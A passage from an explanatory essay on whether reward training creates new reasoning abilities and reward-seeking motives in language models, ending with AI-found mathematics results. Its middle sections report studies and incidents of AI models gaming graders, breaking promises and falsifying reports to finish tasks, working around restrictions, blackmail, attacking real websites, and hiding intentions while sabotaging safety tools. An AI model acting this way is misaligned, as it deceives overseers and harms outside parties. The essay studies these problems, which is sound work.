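The sampler may also have failed to sharpen properly. Karan and Du warn that long texts can require very many rounds of rewriting, and these answers could be up to 8,192 tokens long. The sampler nearly doubled the share of AIME answers that ended in repetition, to 13.1%. Repetitive text is often highly probable, so favoring probable text can make repetition worse. In this experiment, the practical way of sharpening didn't reproduce the gain on hard problems, but an exact one might do better.

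Next, Zhang and colleagues ran the base model and the trained model side by side on the same text. Whenever the two ranked different tokens first, the program wrote the trained model's choice. Everywhere else, it sampled from the base model. Only about 4% of the tokens came from the trained model, but accuracy rose to 18.4%:

| Method | Accuracy | Share of the gain recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0% | 0% |
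| Base model, starting with "Alright" | 13.2% | 35% |
| The same, with the base model's own top choice wherever the two models disagree | 14.7% | 51% |
| Base model, with the trained model's top choice wherever they disagree | 18.4% | 90.5% |
| Trained model | 19.3% | 100% |

The trained model usually begins with "Alright, I have this problem". Making the base model begin with "Alright" recovered about a third of the gain from training. This figure is uncertain because the base model's accuracy varied between 8.2% and 10.3% between runs, and starting with "Alright, I" gave an accuracy of only 11.6%.

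An opening word contains no mathematics, so if it improves the base model's answers, the model must already have been able to write them. The word may lead it to imitate a more careful kind of solution. The base model also wrote 96% of the tokens in the most successful combination. At k = 256, the trained model no longer had an advantage, solving 61.4% of problems against the base model's 61.6%. These results support sharpening, but the researchers graded only final answers. The base model gave more distinct answers to each problem than the trained model, so lucky guesses could have helped it catch up.

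Other results are harder to explain by sharpening. Where the two models disagreed, using the base model's top-ranked token recovered much less than using the trained model's. The two should have worked almost equally well if training had only made the base model choose its top-ranked tokens more often. The trained model had learned which token to write in a particular place, often one that the base model ranked lower.

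The researchers couldn't reduce this knowledge to a simple rule either. In one answer, after the base model had added 404 and 405 to get 809, the trained model supplied the word "Wait", and the base model then generated a question about whether it was counting anything twice. But when a program inserted "Wait" at fixed kinds of positions, accuracy fell to 4.5%. In successful answers to problems the base model had failed, three quarters of the replacements changed ordinary words, and only 2.6% were openings, pauses or similar signs of reflection.

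The combined answers averaged 6,217 tokens, so four percent is about 250 tokens per answer. At each of these, the base model rated another token as more likely, so it gave the trained model's choice a probability of at most one half. The chance that it would make all 250 choices is therefore at most about 10⁻⁷⁵. But that is the probability of one exact series of words. Many other texts reach the same answer, and the base model finds many of them when it gets 256 attempts.

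At k = 256, the combination solved 67.5% of the problems, more than either model alone. A larger pair, with eight billion weights, gave a similar result. The lead over the trained model is statistically significant for the smaller pair, but the lead over the base model isn't quite significant. A trained model's pass@k may therefore understate what it has learned, because the score also reflects the variety lost in training.

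### Skills that appear only in combination

A test can't reveal much new ability if the base model can solve nearly every problem given enough attempts. In Yue and colleagues' experiments, Qwen2.5-7B solved 96.2% of MATH-500 problems at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) before training on outcomes. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) therefore built a task whose solutions the base model didn't know for their paper *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*.

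In one experiment, researchers taught a model several functions that transform strings, one at a time. Suppose f reverses a string and g repeats its last letter. The model would learn that f turns "abc" into "cba" and that g turns "cba" into "cbaa", but would never see the two together. Reinforcement learning then taught it to predict the results of unseen combinations such as g(f("abc")). What it learned also worked on chains of more than two functions, and carried over to a different task if the model knew that task's basic skills. Next-token training on the same data did not produce these results.

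This worked only when the rewards required combining skills. According to Yuan and colleagues, a model that practiced single functions became excellent at them but still couldn't combine them. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the same result for operations on data structures. For example, a single-step task might be to insert 4 at position 2 of the list [1, 2, 3], counting from 0, which gives [1, 2, 4, 3]. A longer task might then delete the number at position 0 and insert 5 at position 1, giving [2, 5, 4, 3]. Training on single steps helped little with long sequences, especially when the steps were of different kinds. Training on sequences improved performance on both single steps and long sequences. A model that instead imitated worked solutions did well on sequence lengths it had seen, but much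 worse than the reward-trained model on longer ones.

Other studies disagree about whether models can combine separately learned skills without practicing the combinations. In *OMEGA* (2025), models trained with rewards on two separate mathematical skills almost always failed at problems that needed both, and they almost never managed to adopt a new strategy. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), a model learned to write programs that simulate moving objects. After reinforcement learning, it passed 60–70% of the tests on several combinations it had never practiced, up from almost none. But it still failed when a problem needed a qualitatively different solution.

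The same idea works with real mathematics problems. *Composition-RL* (Xu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) joins existing problems so that the answer to one is needed for the next. For example, the first problem might ask for X, the sum of the solutions of |2n − 7| = 3, which is 7, and the second might use a number Y that is 6 less than X. A model with 30 billion weights reached 46.4% accuracy on AIME 2024 after training on joined problems, compared with 25.2% after training on the originals. These figures are averages over single attempts, so we can't tell from them whether the base model could have solved the same problems with more attempts.

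Park and colleagues looked for new combinations in the number puzzle Countdown. After practicing with three and four numbers, their models solved 68–75% of puzzles with five numbers and 41–45% of those with six, given 32 attempts. In another experiment, they removed every training puzzle built on the shape A ÷ B + C, including longer versions such as A ÷ B + C + D. The model still learned to use these shapes correctly. Its base model could write them, but very rarely for the right puzzles, even at 512 times the training budget.

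This suggests that the model learned from rewards when to use a shape, if not the shape itself. But the model may have had some practice with the shape, because removing the puzzles built on it doesn't by itself prevent the model from earning rewards with it. For example, if a puzzle was built from 8 − 3 + 2 = 7, a model could also solve it with 8 ÷ 2 + 3.

### Shortcuts that nobody demonstrated

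The clearest case of a new method comes from *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) trained a small transformer from scratch to rewrite strings of symbols, using rules such as replacing "ae" with "c" or "bc" with "a". They first trained it to predict long chains of single steps. They then gave it strings to reduce to one symbol, and rewarded it if the last symbol was right and its output had the proper format.

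The model could write only 256 tokens, which wasn't enough to solve the harder problems one step at a time. In 1,024 attempts, the pretrained model solved 10 of 16 problems at the easiest of five levels, 3 at the second, 1 at the third and none at the last two. After reinforcement learning, the model could solve hard problems within 16 attempts. It had learned shortcuts, such as replacing "bae" with "a" in one step instead of applying two rules in turn. The pretraining text contained no such steps. Later it learned to apply two unrelated rules in a single step.

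Abdulsalam and colleagues compared reinforcement learning with a method that keeps only the successful attempts and trains the model to imitate them. Imitation improved the model faster at first but then leveled off, because the model learned to copy everything in the successful attempts, including invalid steps. Reinforcement learning also used the failures. Suppose that 4 of 16 attempts succeed, and that an invalid step appears in 2 of the successes and 9 of the failures. Imitating the successes teaches the model to take that step half the time. DeepSeek-AI's procedure would score each success about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. The step's total would be 2 × 1.73 − 9 × 0.58, or about −1.8, so training would make the step less likely.

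These shortcuts are new procedures by any ordinary standard, and the researchers could check each one against the known rules. But each shortcut combines steps the model could already take, and the limit on length was the main reason the problems were hard. With more space, the pretrained model might have solved some of these problems one step at a time. A similar experiment on simplifying logical circuits with Qwen3-4B also produced valid shortcuts, including for a type of simplification that training had never required.

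Another way past the base model's limit is to give it correct solutions to problems it rarely or never solves. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) sampled 256 attempts at each mathematics problem, then chose ten problems that a model could barely solve and ten that it could not solve at all. They had a teacher write solutions and briefly trained the model to imitate them. They then used reinforcement learning on problems of suitable difficulty, and repeated the cycle three times. Across five starting models with seven or eight billion weights, pass@256 rose by an average of 9.8 points, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points.

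Sharpening the starting model can't explain a rise in pass@256. But the model also imitated the teacher's solutions, so Cai and colleagues haven't shown that rewards alone would have produced the rise. Their result is consistent with a few examples making success possible and rewards making it reliable.

### Three cases that depend on the starting model

These findings conflict only if reinforcement learning must have the same effect on every model. Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, argues that the effect depends on what the base model can already do. Qu proposes measuring how often the model produces a complete solution, and how reliably it carries out each component skill when told which one to use. This gives three cases:

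- **Amplification:** the model already finds complete solutions within a practical number of attempts. Reinforcement learning makes them more frequent, so pass@1 rises much more than pass@k at large k.
- **Composition-limited:** the model has the component skills but almost never combines them into a complete solution. Reinforcement learning can teach the combination if some attempts succeed, and then pass@k rises at large k too. If none do, the model needs examples, easier problems or rewards for partial progress.
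- **Acquisition-limited:** the model lacks some of the component skills and complete solutions are rare. It first needs more training on those skills.

On this account, Yue and colleagues mostly studied amplification, and Yuan and colleagues studied a composition-limited case.

Qu tested the idea with two operations on five-digit strings. F moves the first digit to the end, and G adds three to the first digit, dropping any carry. Applying F to 48213 gives 82134, and then applying G gives 12134. Each problem required two to four operations, including both F and G, and the model earned a reward only if every step was right.

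Qu gave three small models different amounts of preparation, then trained them all with the same reinforcement learning. The table shows pass@1 on new problems before and after that training:

| Preparation | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| F only | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| F, then 100 combinations | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| F, then 300 combinations | 0.3% → 17.2% | 0.1% → 23.4% | 0.5% → 39.9% |
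| F and G separately | 0% → 0% | 0% → 47.6% | 0% → 0% |
| F and G, then 100 combinations | 6.4% → 45.2% | 54.8% → 97.9% | 4.6% → 31.1% |
| F and G, then 300 combinations | 75.1% → 98.8% | 96.0% → 98.9% | 19.2% → 86.8% |

Both Qwen models could carry out F and G almost perfectly, but reinforcement learning didn't teach them to combine the two. It helped a great deal after they had seen 100 combinations. Pass@64 also rose, from 18% to 48% for the first model and from 7% to 32% for the second, so training did more than make the models reliable on problems they could already solve.

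Gemma learned the combination without any examples. Qu checked its 2,000 training problems afterwards and found that, before reinforcement learning, it had solved 6 of them at least once in 64 attempts each. If it solved each of these once, its success rate was about 1 in 21,000. Reinforcement learning raised this to nearly 50%. A person who saw the model fail thousands of times and later succeed about half the time would probably say that it had learned something, although one could also call this sharpening, because the model already gave correct answers very occasionally.

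*Select and Improve* (2026) reports a similar dependence on examples. A model trained on some two-part arithmetic problems learned through rewards to solve problems with three to five parts, but a model trained only on the separate parts didn't improve. The paper notes that this is in tension with Yuan and colleagues' result. Qu's account suggests that the results differ because some models happen to produce a first correct combination and others don't.

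The three cases help organize the evidence, but Qu's experiments mainly support one part of the account. Every model that improved had already produced at least a few complete solutions. This follows from how the training works, because a group of attempts that all fail gives no signal. Measuring the component skills was less informative. After 300 examples, models that had seen G only within combinations could use it there but almost always failed to carry it out alone. Qu acknowledges that the experiments don't show that measuring component skills improves predictions. Knowing both operations did help indirectly, because the same 100 examples led to success only in models that already knew G.

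### Small models and short training

Most of this evidence comes from models that are very small by 2026 standards and were trained only briefly. Yue and colleagues' largest model had 32 billion weights, and Qu's had fewer than two billion. Zhang and colleagues tested their model after 460 training steps, and Qu's models were trained for 150, compared with 10,400 for DeepSeek's R1-Zero in early 2025.

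Short training runs could miss important effects that appear late. In Abdulsalam and colleagues' experiment, shortcuts started to become common only after about 5,000 rounds of training, and overtook single steps after about 12,500. Rounds of training aren't comparable between such different models, but someone who had stopped that experiment early would have concluded that rewards only strengthen existing habits. Yue and colleagues leave open whether much more training would take a model beyond what its base model can do.

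A larger base model can produce complete solutions to more problems, so more of what it gains from rewards would count as amplification. But it also has more skills to combine and more first successes to learn from, so training could take it further beyond what it could already solve. If training raises the success rate on one problem from 1 in 20,000 attempts to 1 in 2, it may raise the rate on a harder problem to 1 in 20,000, and further training could then repeat the process. Each stage would look like amplification of the one before, but the final model would solve problems that its base model would practically never solve. None of these studies compares a frontier model with its own base model at large k, so they can't show how far this process has gone in the strongest systems.

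## Whether training on outcomes makes models pursue outcomes

A model can be good at searching for solutions without a general tendency to pursue results. Reward training could create such a tendency, because a model can succeed at almost any task by working out what earns the reward and then doing it. Reward training could also produce a large collection of habits that happened to succeed. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) mentions a well-known example from video games, in which researchers rewarded an agent for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run to the right rather than to look for coins.

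*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* distinguishes habits from motivations in a similar way. If training rewards grabbing trash, a network may develop a circuit that makes it grab trash whenever some is near. A network with a reward-seeking motivation instead favors whatever it predicts will earn reward, so it would stop grabbing trash once it learned that this no longer earned reward. Such a motivation is still much less than a long-term goal. According to Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, a reward-seeker pursues only the reward for its current actions, so different copies of it generally don't share a goal.

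### Changing what a model believes about its grader

A grader is the automated process that scores a model's output. Graders mostly reward what developers want, so a model that does what the grader rewards will usually behave the same as one that does what its developers want. To tell the two apart, Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI changed what models believed about the grader and measured how the models' behavior changed.

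The researchers generated thousands of articles, memos and style guides in which a made-up fact was true, and trained the model on them with the ordinary next-token loss. They didn't put the fact in the prompt because a model might treat it as false or as part of a test. The documents described what the grader preferred but contained no examples of an AI acting on those preferences, so the model had no such behavior to copy.

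In early trials, the documents covered only one party's preferences, and models assumed that others shared them. One model that the researchers had trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned that European law required a certain coding style. It adopted the style because it concluded that the leadership must support the law. The researchers therefore always set two parties against each other. One copy of a model learned that the grader rewards list comprehensions, a compact way to build a list in Python, while users prefer loops. Another copy learned the reverse. The difference between them is

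$$\Delta = \ln\frac{R_1}{1-R_1} - \ln\frac{R_2}{1-R_2}$$

where R₁ is the share of programs with comprehensions when the model believes the grader favors them, and R₂ is the share when it believes users do. For example, shares of 70% and 40% give a gap of 1.25 in the grader's favor.

Højmark and colleagues tested four versions of OpenAI's o3, from early to late in one reinforcement learning run without safety training. They made 36 copies of each version, covering three harmless points of coding style and every pairing of the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and European law. Across 14 coding evaluations, later versions sided more with the grader against each of the other three. Preferences changed much less in pairs without the grader, so the later versions hadn't just become more responsive to all such documents. The increase was clear on short Python tasks and on a task about keeping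 promises, but the evidence was mixed on two others.

In a further experiment, the researchers set honesty against finishing the job. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, then choose between keeping its word and completing a coding task. The table shows how often it broke the promise:

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing and leadership wants honesty | Believes the reverse | Ratio of the odds |
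|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 2 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 68 |

The late version had broken the promise about as often before it saw any documents, so the belief that the grader rewards finishing hardly changed its behavior. The large change came from the belief that the grader rewards honesty. A second test, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports, showed a similar pattern.

These results are hard to explain by a fixed habit, because a habit of writing single quotes would not make a model switch to double quotes after reading a false document about its grader. The method also worked fairly well on models that the researchers had trained to please a known party, although it failed to identify the one trained to please users in three of four evaluations. Højmark and colleagues found an average shift towards the grader of 86 percentage points in a version of the open model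 gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research had rewarded for passing tests by any means, compared with 33 in the original. For another model, Kimi K2.5, the shift rose only from 2 to 15 points.

The evidence for an increase during ordinary training comes from one run of one model, mostly on short tasks. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to replicate it on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after outcome-based training, and found no effect. Olmo may have had too little of this training, or the documents may not have changed its beliefs enough. Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents and training many times, and warn that a negative result on a new model could be due to a poor setup.

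They also cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Fable 5 internally represents environments differently depending on how easy they are to cheat in, and that this distinction grew during training. Pushing the model's activations away from its representation of the grader changed its behavior and lowered its reward. As with the planned rhymes, this intervention is stronger evidence than a probe alone.

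### How traits spread during training

Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe the spread of a trait with the Price equation from evolutionary biology. In its simplest form, the equation is

$$\Delta \bar z = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(w, z)}{\bar w}$$

Here z is 1 if an attempt shows the trait and 0 if it doesn't, w is the factor by which training multiplies the attempt's probability, and the bars mark averages. The covariance is positive if attempts with the trait tend to gain more probability than the others.

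Suppose a model makes 16 attempts, and in eight of them it works out what the tests will check. Six of those eight succeed, compared with two of the other eight. If training multiplies the probability of each success by 1.1 and each failure by 0.9, the combined weight of the attempts that work out the tests rises from 8 to 6 × 1.1 + 2 × 0.9 = 8.4. The total weight stays at 16, so their share rises from 50% to 52.5%. If the pattern continued, after a hundred such updates the model would work out what the tests will check in nearly every attempt.

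Training on outcomes reinforces traits that accompany success, even if they don't cause it. If a model tended to boast in its successful attempts, for example, training would make it boast more, which Soubki and colleagues call hitchhiking. Their estimates of how traits would change closely matched the actual changes in language models trained with the same group-based procedure that DeepSeek-AI used. The reinforced traits may or may not include a tendency to pursue outcomes.

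In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues introduce a framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more common. For example, *Physics of RL* proposes that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge.

To see how this could happen, suppose that a developer can run 1,000 updates. A narrow trick works on one kind of task, and each update on that kind of task multiplies the trick's relative probability by 1.02. Working out what the grader rewards starts out 1,000 times less likely than the trick and gains only a factor of 1.01 per update, but it gains on every kind of task.

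| Kinds of task | Updates per kind | Growth of each narrow trick | Growth of the general strategy | Final ratio of general strategy to trick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 400 million | 21,000 | Far below 1 |
| 10 | 100 | 7.2 | 21,000 | 2.9 |
| 100 | 10 | 1.2 | 21,000 | 17 |

The general strategy becomes dominant under varied training even though it is less useful than the trick on each task. *Physics of RL* reports a similar result from a more detailed toy model, in which enough variety can make reward-seeking dominant even when it starts very rare.

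This depends on lessons from one kind of task carrying over to others. "Do what the developers intended" is also a general strategy, and training would reinforce it just as quickly if graders always rewarded it. Reward-seeking has an advantage only where the grader's scores differ from what the developers wanted, for example when a program can pass its tests by cheating. Training on varied tasks therefore favors general strategies, but the quality of the graders helps determine which one the model learns.

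### Working around obstacles

Models have also persisted when they should have stopped. In October 2026, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites and had worked around a restriction in most cases.

Claude may have been pursuing the result of the task. Or training may have rewarded trying another route when one is blocked, leaving Claude with a habit of doing so even when the result no longer matters. It may also have been imitating persistent people, since programmers write about getting past an error more often than about giving up.

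Imitation is a serious possibility even when a model seems to have goals of its own. Claude blackmailed people in earlier tests, and Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* reports that Anthropic traced this mainly to internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation.

A model's beliefs about its situation also matter. Anthropic found earlier cases in which models had reached the open internet during security tests. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, Claude had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software, and Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company's website in four separate runs. These actions were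 harmful, but they're weak evidence that the models would knowingly attack real targets. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a check of other recent evaluations. Models had exploited setup mistakes in their closed test environments, but Anthropic found no case in which one broke out to reach outside systems it wasn't supposed to access.

To distinguish the three explanations, researchers could recreate an incident and change one thing at a time:

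| Change | Pursuing the result | Rewarded habit | Imitating persistent people |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model learns that an honest report of the obstacle counts as success | Reports it | Often works around it anyway | Mostly reports it |
| The usual tricks fail but an unfamiliar route would work | Finds the new route | Repeats the usual tricks | Tries what people would try |
| The model plays a cautious clerk who still has to finish the task | Looks for a way around | Tries the usual tricks | Stops and asks |
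| The base model faces the same situation | Rarely persists, if training caused the pursuit | Rarely persists | Already persists |

No single row would settle the question, because a good imitator also adapts. But habit or imitation would not easily explain a model that reported the obstacle when reporting it counted as success, and kept finding new ways around it in every role when reporting didn't count.

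The experiments on o3 resemble the first row, since they changed what the model believed would count as success. The results are evidence against a simple habit, but imitation may still play a part. A base model's training data includes descriptions of students who study only for the exam, and reward training could make the model more likely to act like them. In that case, the trait would have come from people, and training on outcomes would have made it dominant.

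### Whether good conduct survives

Byrnes expects the decency that models inherit from human text to erode as more of their ability comes from rewards for competence. In the discussion of *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, he argued that a system that keeps inventing new fields without human help needs some way to decide which ideas to keep. He thinks only a test of what works can do this without errors piling up. Each update would then move the weights towards whatever passes that test, until pretraining had almost no influence left.

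One reader was moderately optimistic that character training could prevent this. Developers would first teach the model a character compatible with pursuing results, such as a good scientist or entrepreneur who never does anything very dangerous, and then keep reinforcing it as the model learned. The reader thought this was more than 50% likely to produce nice AIs, but was less confident about superintelligence. The discussion also compared models with people, who get better at pursuing a subgoal but often notice when it conflicts with what they value, and correct course.

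Byrnes replied that character training depends on imitation. It works because, in human text, people who write "I will be honest" usually go on to be honest. If they had always gone on to lie, the same training would produce a liar. The further the weights move from their pretrained state, the less reason there is to expect character training to work. If developers instead had a separate, unchanging model judge the behavior, Byrnes expects that strong training against the judge would teach the model to fool it, and that weak training could not correct a model that had drifted far enough. *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* adds that the training text contains no examples of a superintelligent AI, so the model would have to extrapolate how its character would behave.

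Another reader doubted that looking for chances to cheat would raise a model's reward overall. Suppose a model could cheat unnoticed on 1% of tasks, which it would otherwise fail, but looking for these chances reduced its reward on every task by 2%. Training would then select against looking. Byrnes thinks the reduction would be small for a capable system, since even people switch easily between talking about a television character and talking about the actor. The reader's argument seems right as long as graders are hard to fool, but it gets weaker as models get better at spotting graders' mistakes.

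There is some evidence on each side. IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* describes an Anthropic experiment on real coding environments in which a model that had learned to cheat began to hide its intentions, cooperate with malicious actors and sabotage safety tools, though nobody had trained or told it to. Højmark and colleagues note that developers can partly prevent cheating from spreading to other bad behaviour by reducing the difference between what they ask for and what they reward, for example by telling the model during training that the cheating is allowed.

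Rewards can strengthen good conduct as well as erode it. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI used reinforcement learning to reward truthfulness, fairness, awareness of risk and willingness to accept correction in realistic situations. The models improved on dozens of measures of good conduct, including in areas the training hadn't covered, and the gains persisted when testers put the models under pressure.

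But a reward-seeker would also do well on such measures if it expected the grader to reward good conduct. A better test would combine the two kinds of experiment by giving a model this training, teaching it that its grader rewards finishing the job by any means, and checking whether it still keeps its promises. The late version of o3, which had no safety training, mostly did not keep its promises.

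## New results that no person had written down

In 2026, language models solved problems whose solutions had never been written down, so they can't have copied the answers. These results come from the strongest models, whereas most of the training experiments used small ones. But nobody repeated the work with one component removed, so these results aren't experiments. We can still ask how the successful argument in each case was selected from the unsuccessful ones.

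### Systems built around a checker

Two earlier systems from Google DeepMind are a useful comparison because programmers wrote their search explicitly. AlphaProof (2024) writes proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. A network proposes a step, and Lean either rejects it or returns what remains to be proved. A tree search like AlphaGo Zero's then selects which line of proof to extend, and the network trains on the proofs that the search finds. Together with a geometry program, AlphaProof solved four of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a silver medal, though some solutions took days.

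AlphaEvolve (2025) uses language models trained on a great deal of human code to suggest changes to a program, but it selects among the results by score. A second program scores each new version, and the system keeps the best ones as starting points for further changes. It found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The best method known before that, from 1969, needed 49.

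Checking each step greatly reduces the number of tries a proof needs. Suppose a proof has 20 hard steps and a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding each. The chance of writing the whole proof in one go is 10⁻⁶⁰. If a checker could recognize each right step before the model moved on, the model would need about 1,000 tries per step, or 20,000 in total. Lean can check only that a step is valid, not that it helps complete the proof, so AlphaProof's network also has to estimate how promising a position is.

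Checking only complete proofs helps much less. Ten thousand independent attempts contribute about 13 bits by the measure in Byrnes's example. With that many attempts, the model will probably solve a problem that it solves once in 10,000 tries, but it will almost certainly not find a proof that has a probability of 10⁻⁵⁰ per attempt.

### Ten thousand agents and one vortex

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. One of the million-dollar Millennium Prize problems asks whether a smooth flow can "blow up", reaching infinite speed in a finite time. In September 2026, OpenAI proved that it can when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

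The force makes it possible to approach the problem backward. For a fluid of constant density with velocity u, pressure p and viscosity ν, the force is

$$f = \frac{\partial u}{\partial t} + (u\cdot\nabla)u + \nabla p - \nu\,\Delta u$$

One can choose a flow that blows up and calculate the force it would need, but this force usually becomes infinite too. An example with a single number shows how to avoid this. Let x = 1/(1 − t), which becomes infinite at t = 1 and changes at the rate 1/(1 − t)². If x must satisfy x′ = −x + f, then f also becomes infinite. If x must satisfy x′ = x² + f, then f is zero because x′ equals x².

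OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes a solution in which a vortex spirals inward and stretches into a long, thin strand. The terms for acceleration, pressure, momentum and viscosity grow without limit, but they cancel precisely enough to leave a smooth force.

On September 1, OpenAI set a new internal model to work on all the open Millennium Prize problems and a few others. The company ran many copies of the model as agents that could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and send messages within their group. It assigned some groups to prove that fluid flows always stay smooth, and others to prove that they can blow up.

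After about 50 hours, a group of nearly 100 agents had shown that solutions to the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity, can blow up without any outside force. OpenAI's researchers then judged Navier–Stokes to be the most promising problem, so they moved agents to it from the other Millennium problems and added the Euler result to the agents' prompts. They encouraged the groups to try different approaches, and later used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to merge the most useful insights from each group into new prompts. The group that succeeded, which had about 10,000 agents and had received such prompts, finished 88 hours after the effort began. Another model took 17 more hours to formalize the proof in Lean.

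This work involved selection by outcome at several stages. The researchers chose the problem after seeing the Euler result, Codex picked out intermediate findings worth keeping, and the agents presumably dropped approaches that failed. The process was closer to a search that checks its steps than to 10,000 independent guesses, although no program certified the steps and Lean seems to have been used only at the end.

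The agents wrote about 130 billion tokens on this problem, or roughly 13 million each. Simon Willison calculated that the 300 billion tokens used on all the problems would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra, a weaker model. OpenAI switched the agents to a further-trained version of the model during the effort, so we can't tell from its account how much of the success came from training and how much from the number of agents.

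Part of the approach came from people. Scientific American reports that the mathematicians Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had realized that a force acting on a fluid might be enough by itself to break the equations for the fluid's motion. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic took up their approach and used Anthropic's models to work through the possibilities. On August 15, after about a year, they proved that the Euler equations blow up when a force acts on the fluid.

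OpenAI started its own effort after hearing a rumor that it later connected to this work. Scientific American also reports Buckmaster's allegation that OpenAI tackled the problem after learning which method he and Alpöge were using. OpenAI denies this. Buckmaster and Alpöge had been putting their drafts into Codex, and *anaguma's Shortform* (anaguma, 2024) quotes a post in which Buckmaster describes asking OpenAI whether its model had trained on those sessions. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the work before its release, and that the two sides' proofs differ significantly. It considers it unlikely that anonymized data from the pair's use of its products helped to improve its models, but can't rule it out.

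If the drafts influenced the model, it had more human work to imitate than the published literature. According to OpenAI, though, the pair had solved the forced Euler problem but not yet Navier–Stokes, so the model still had no finished Navier–Stokes proof to copy. The rumor may also have helped, because knowing that a problem can be solved is a good reason to spend millions of dollars on it. In November, Buckmaster and Alpöge released a heavily AI-assisted proof that a fluid can blow up with no outside force, as Terence Tao reported on his blog.

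### Hundreds of problems, mostly with one prompt

Other results came from much simpler setups. An OpenAI model disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. OpenAI describes it as a general-purpose reasoning model that was not trained specifically for mathematics or set up to search through proof strategies.

In October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems. It had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent. The average result took as much computation as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*.

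Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, very roughly estimate this at 1 to 20 million tokens, about as many as a single agent wrote on Navier–Stokes and thousands of times fewer than the whole group wrote. OpenAI counts 63% of the 372 problems as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. Only 21% of the results are counterexamples, so skill at finding unusual objects can't explain the model's success.

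OpenAI published only its successes, so there was some selection between problems. Picking 372 results from 4,000 problems supplies log₂(4,000/372), or about 3.4 bits of information, per result. *OpenAI, updated* (Persiflage, 2026) repeats a rumor that OpenAI tried about 500 problems to get an earlier set of ten proofs, which would be about 5.6 bits per proof. Failure counts matter for judging a model's reliability, but this much selection can't explain a correct proof dozens of pages long.

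The model must therefore have done most of the work of finding each proof within an attempt. Millions of tokens are enough to try and discard many ideas, and a Pro setting may also run several lines of reasoning in parallel. Written search is a likely explanation, but it is hard to confirm because OpenAI published summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten results, and a summary leaves out most of the failed ideas.

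A proof checker doesn't seem to have guided most of this work. When Leech and colleagues wrote, 42% of the results had a complete Lean proof. For the ten earlier results, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* says the model wrote the Lean versions after it had found the arguments. Some mistakes also got past less formal checks. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error invalidated one October manuscript and two others that depended on it. Leech and colleagues count 14 more manuscripts that needed repairs, which they consider normal for new mathematics.

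The most admired October result came from outside the standard procedure and presumably took far more computation. It concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The relevant zeros have real parts between 0 and 1, and the Riemann hypothesis is that these real parts all equal 1/2. The model's 199-page proof excludes zeros with real parts above 7/8 and, by symmetry, below 1/8, so the usual estimate of the number of primes below x is off by at most about x^(7/8). For x = 10²⁴ this bound is about 10²¹, whereas the Riemann hypothesis would give about 10¹².

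Later that month, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. The result implies the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension, which concerns how little room is needed to turn a needle. People had settled the three-dimensional case only in 2025. According to OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, the models found the proof on October 18 and it was formalized in Lean the next day, so the formal check again followed the discovery.

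A proof of the full Riemann hypothesis followed in November, from Alpöge working with Anthropic's model Claude. In *Initial Thoughts on RH*, the number theorist Frank Calegari, writing as Persiflage (2026), describes the announcement as a record of interaction between man and machine. He says that Alpöge is perhaps better than anyone else at getting new theorems out of AI, but doesn't know how much of this is skill and how much is access to better models and more computing power. When a person steers a model this way, that person does some of the selection by judging which replies are worth pursuing.

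### A counterexample and a broken signature scheme

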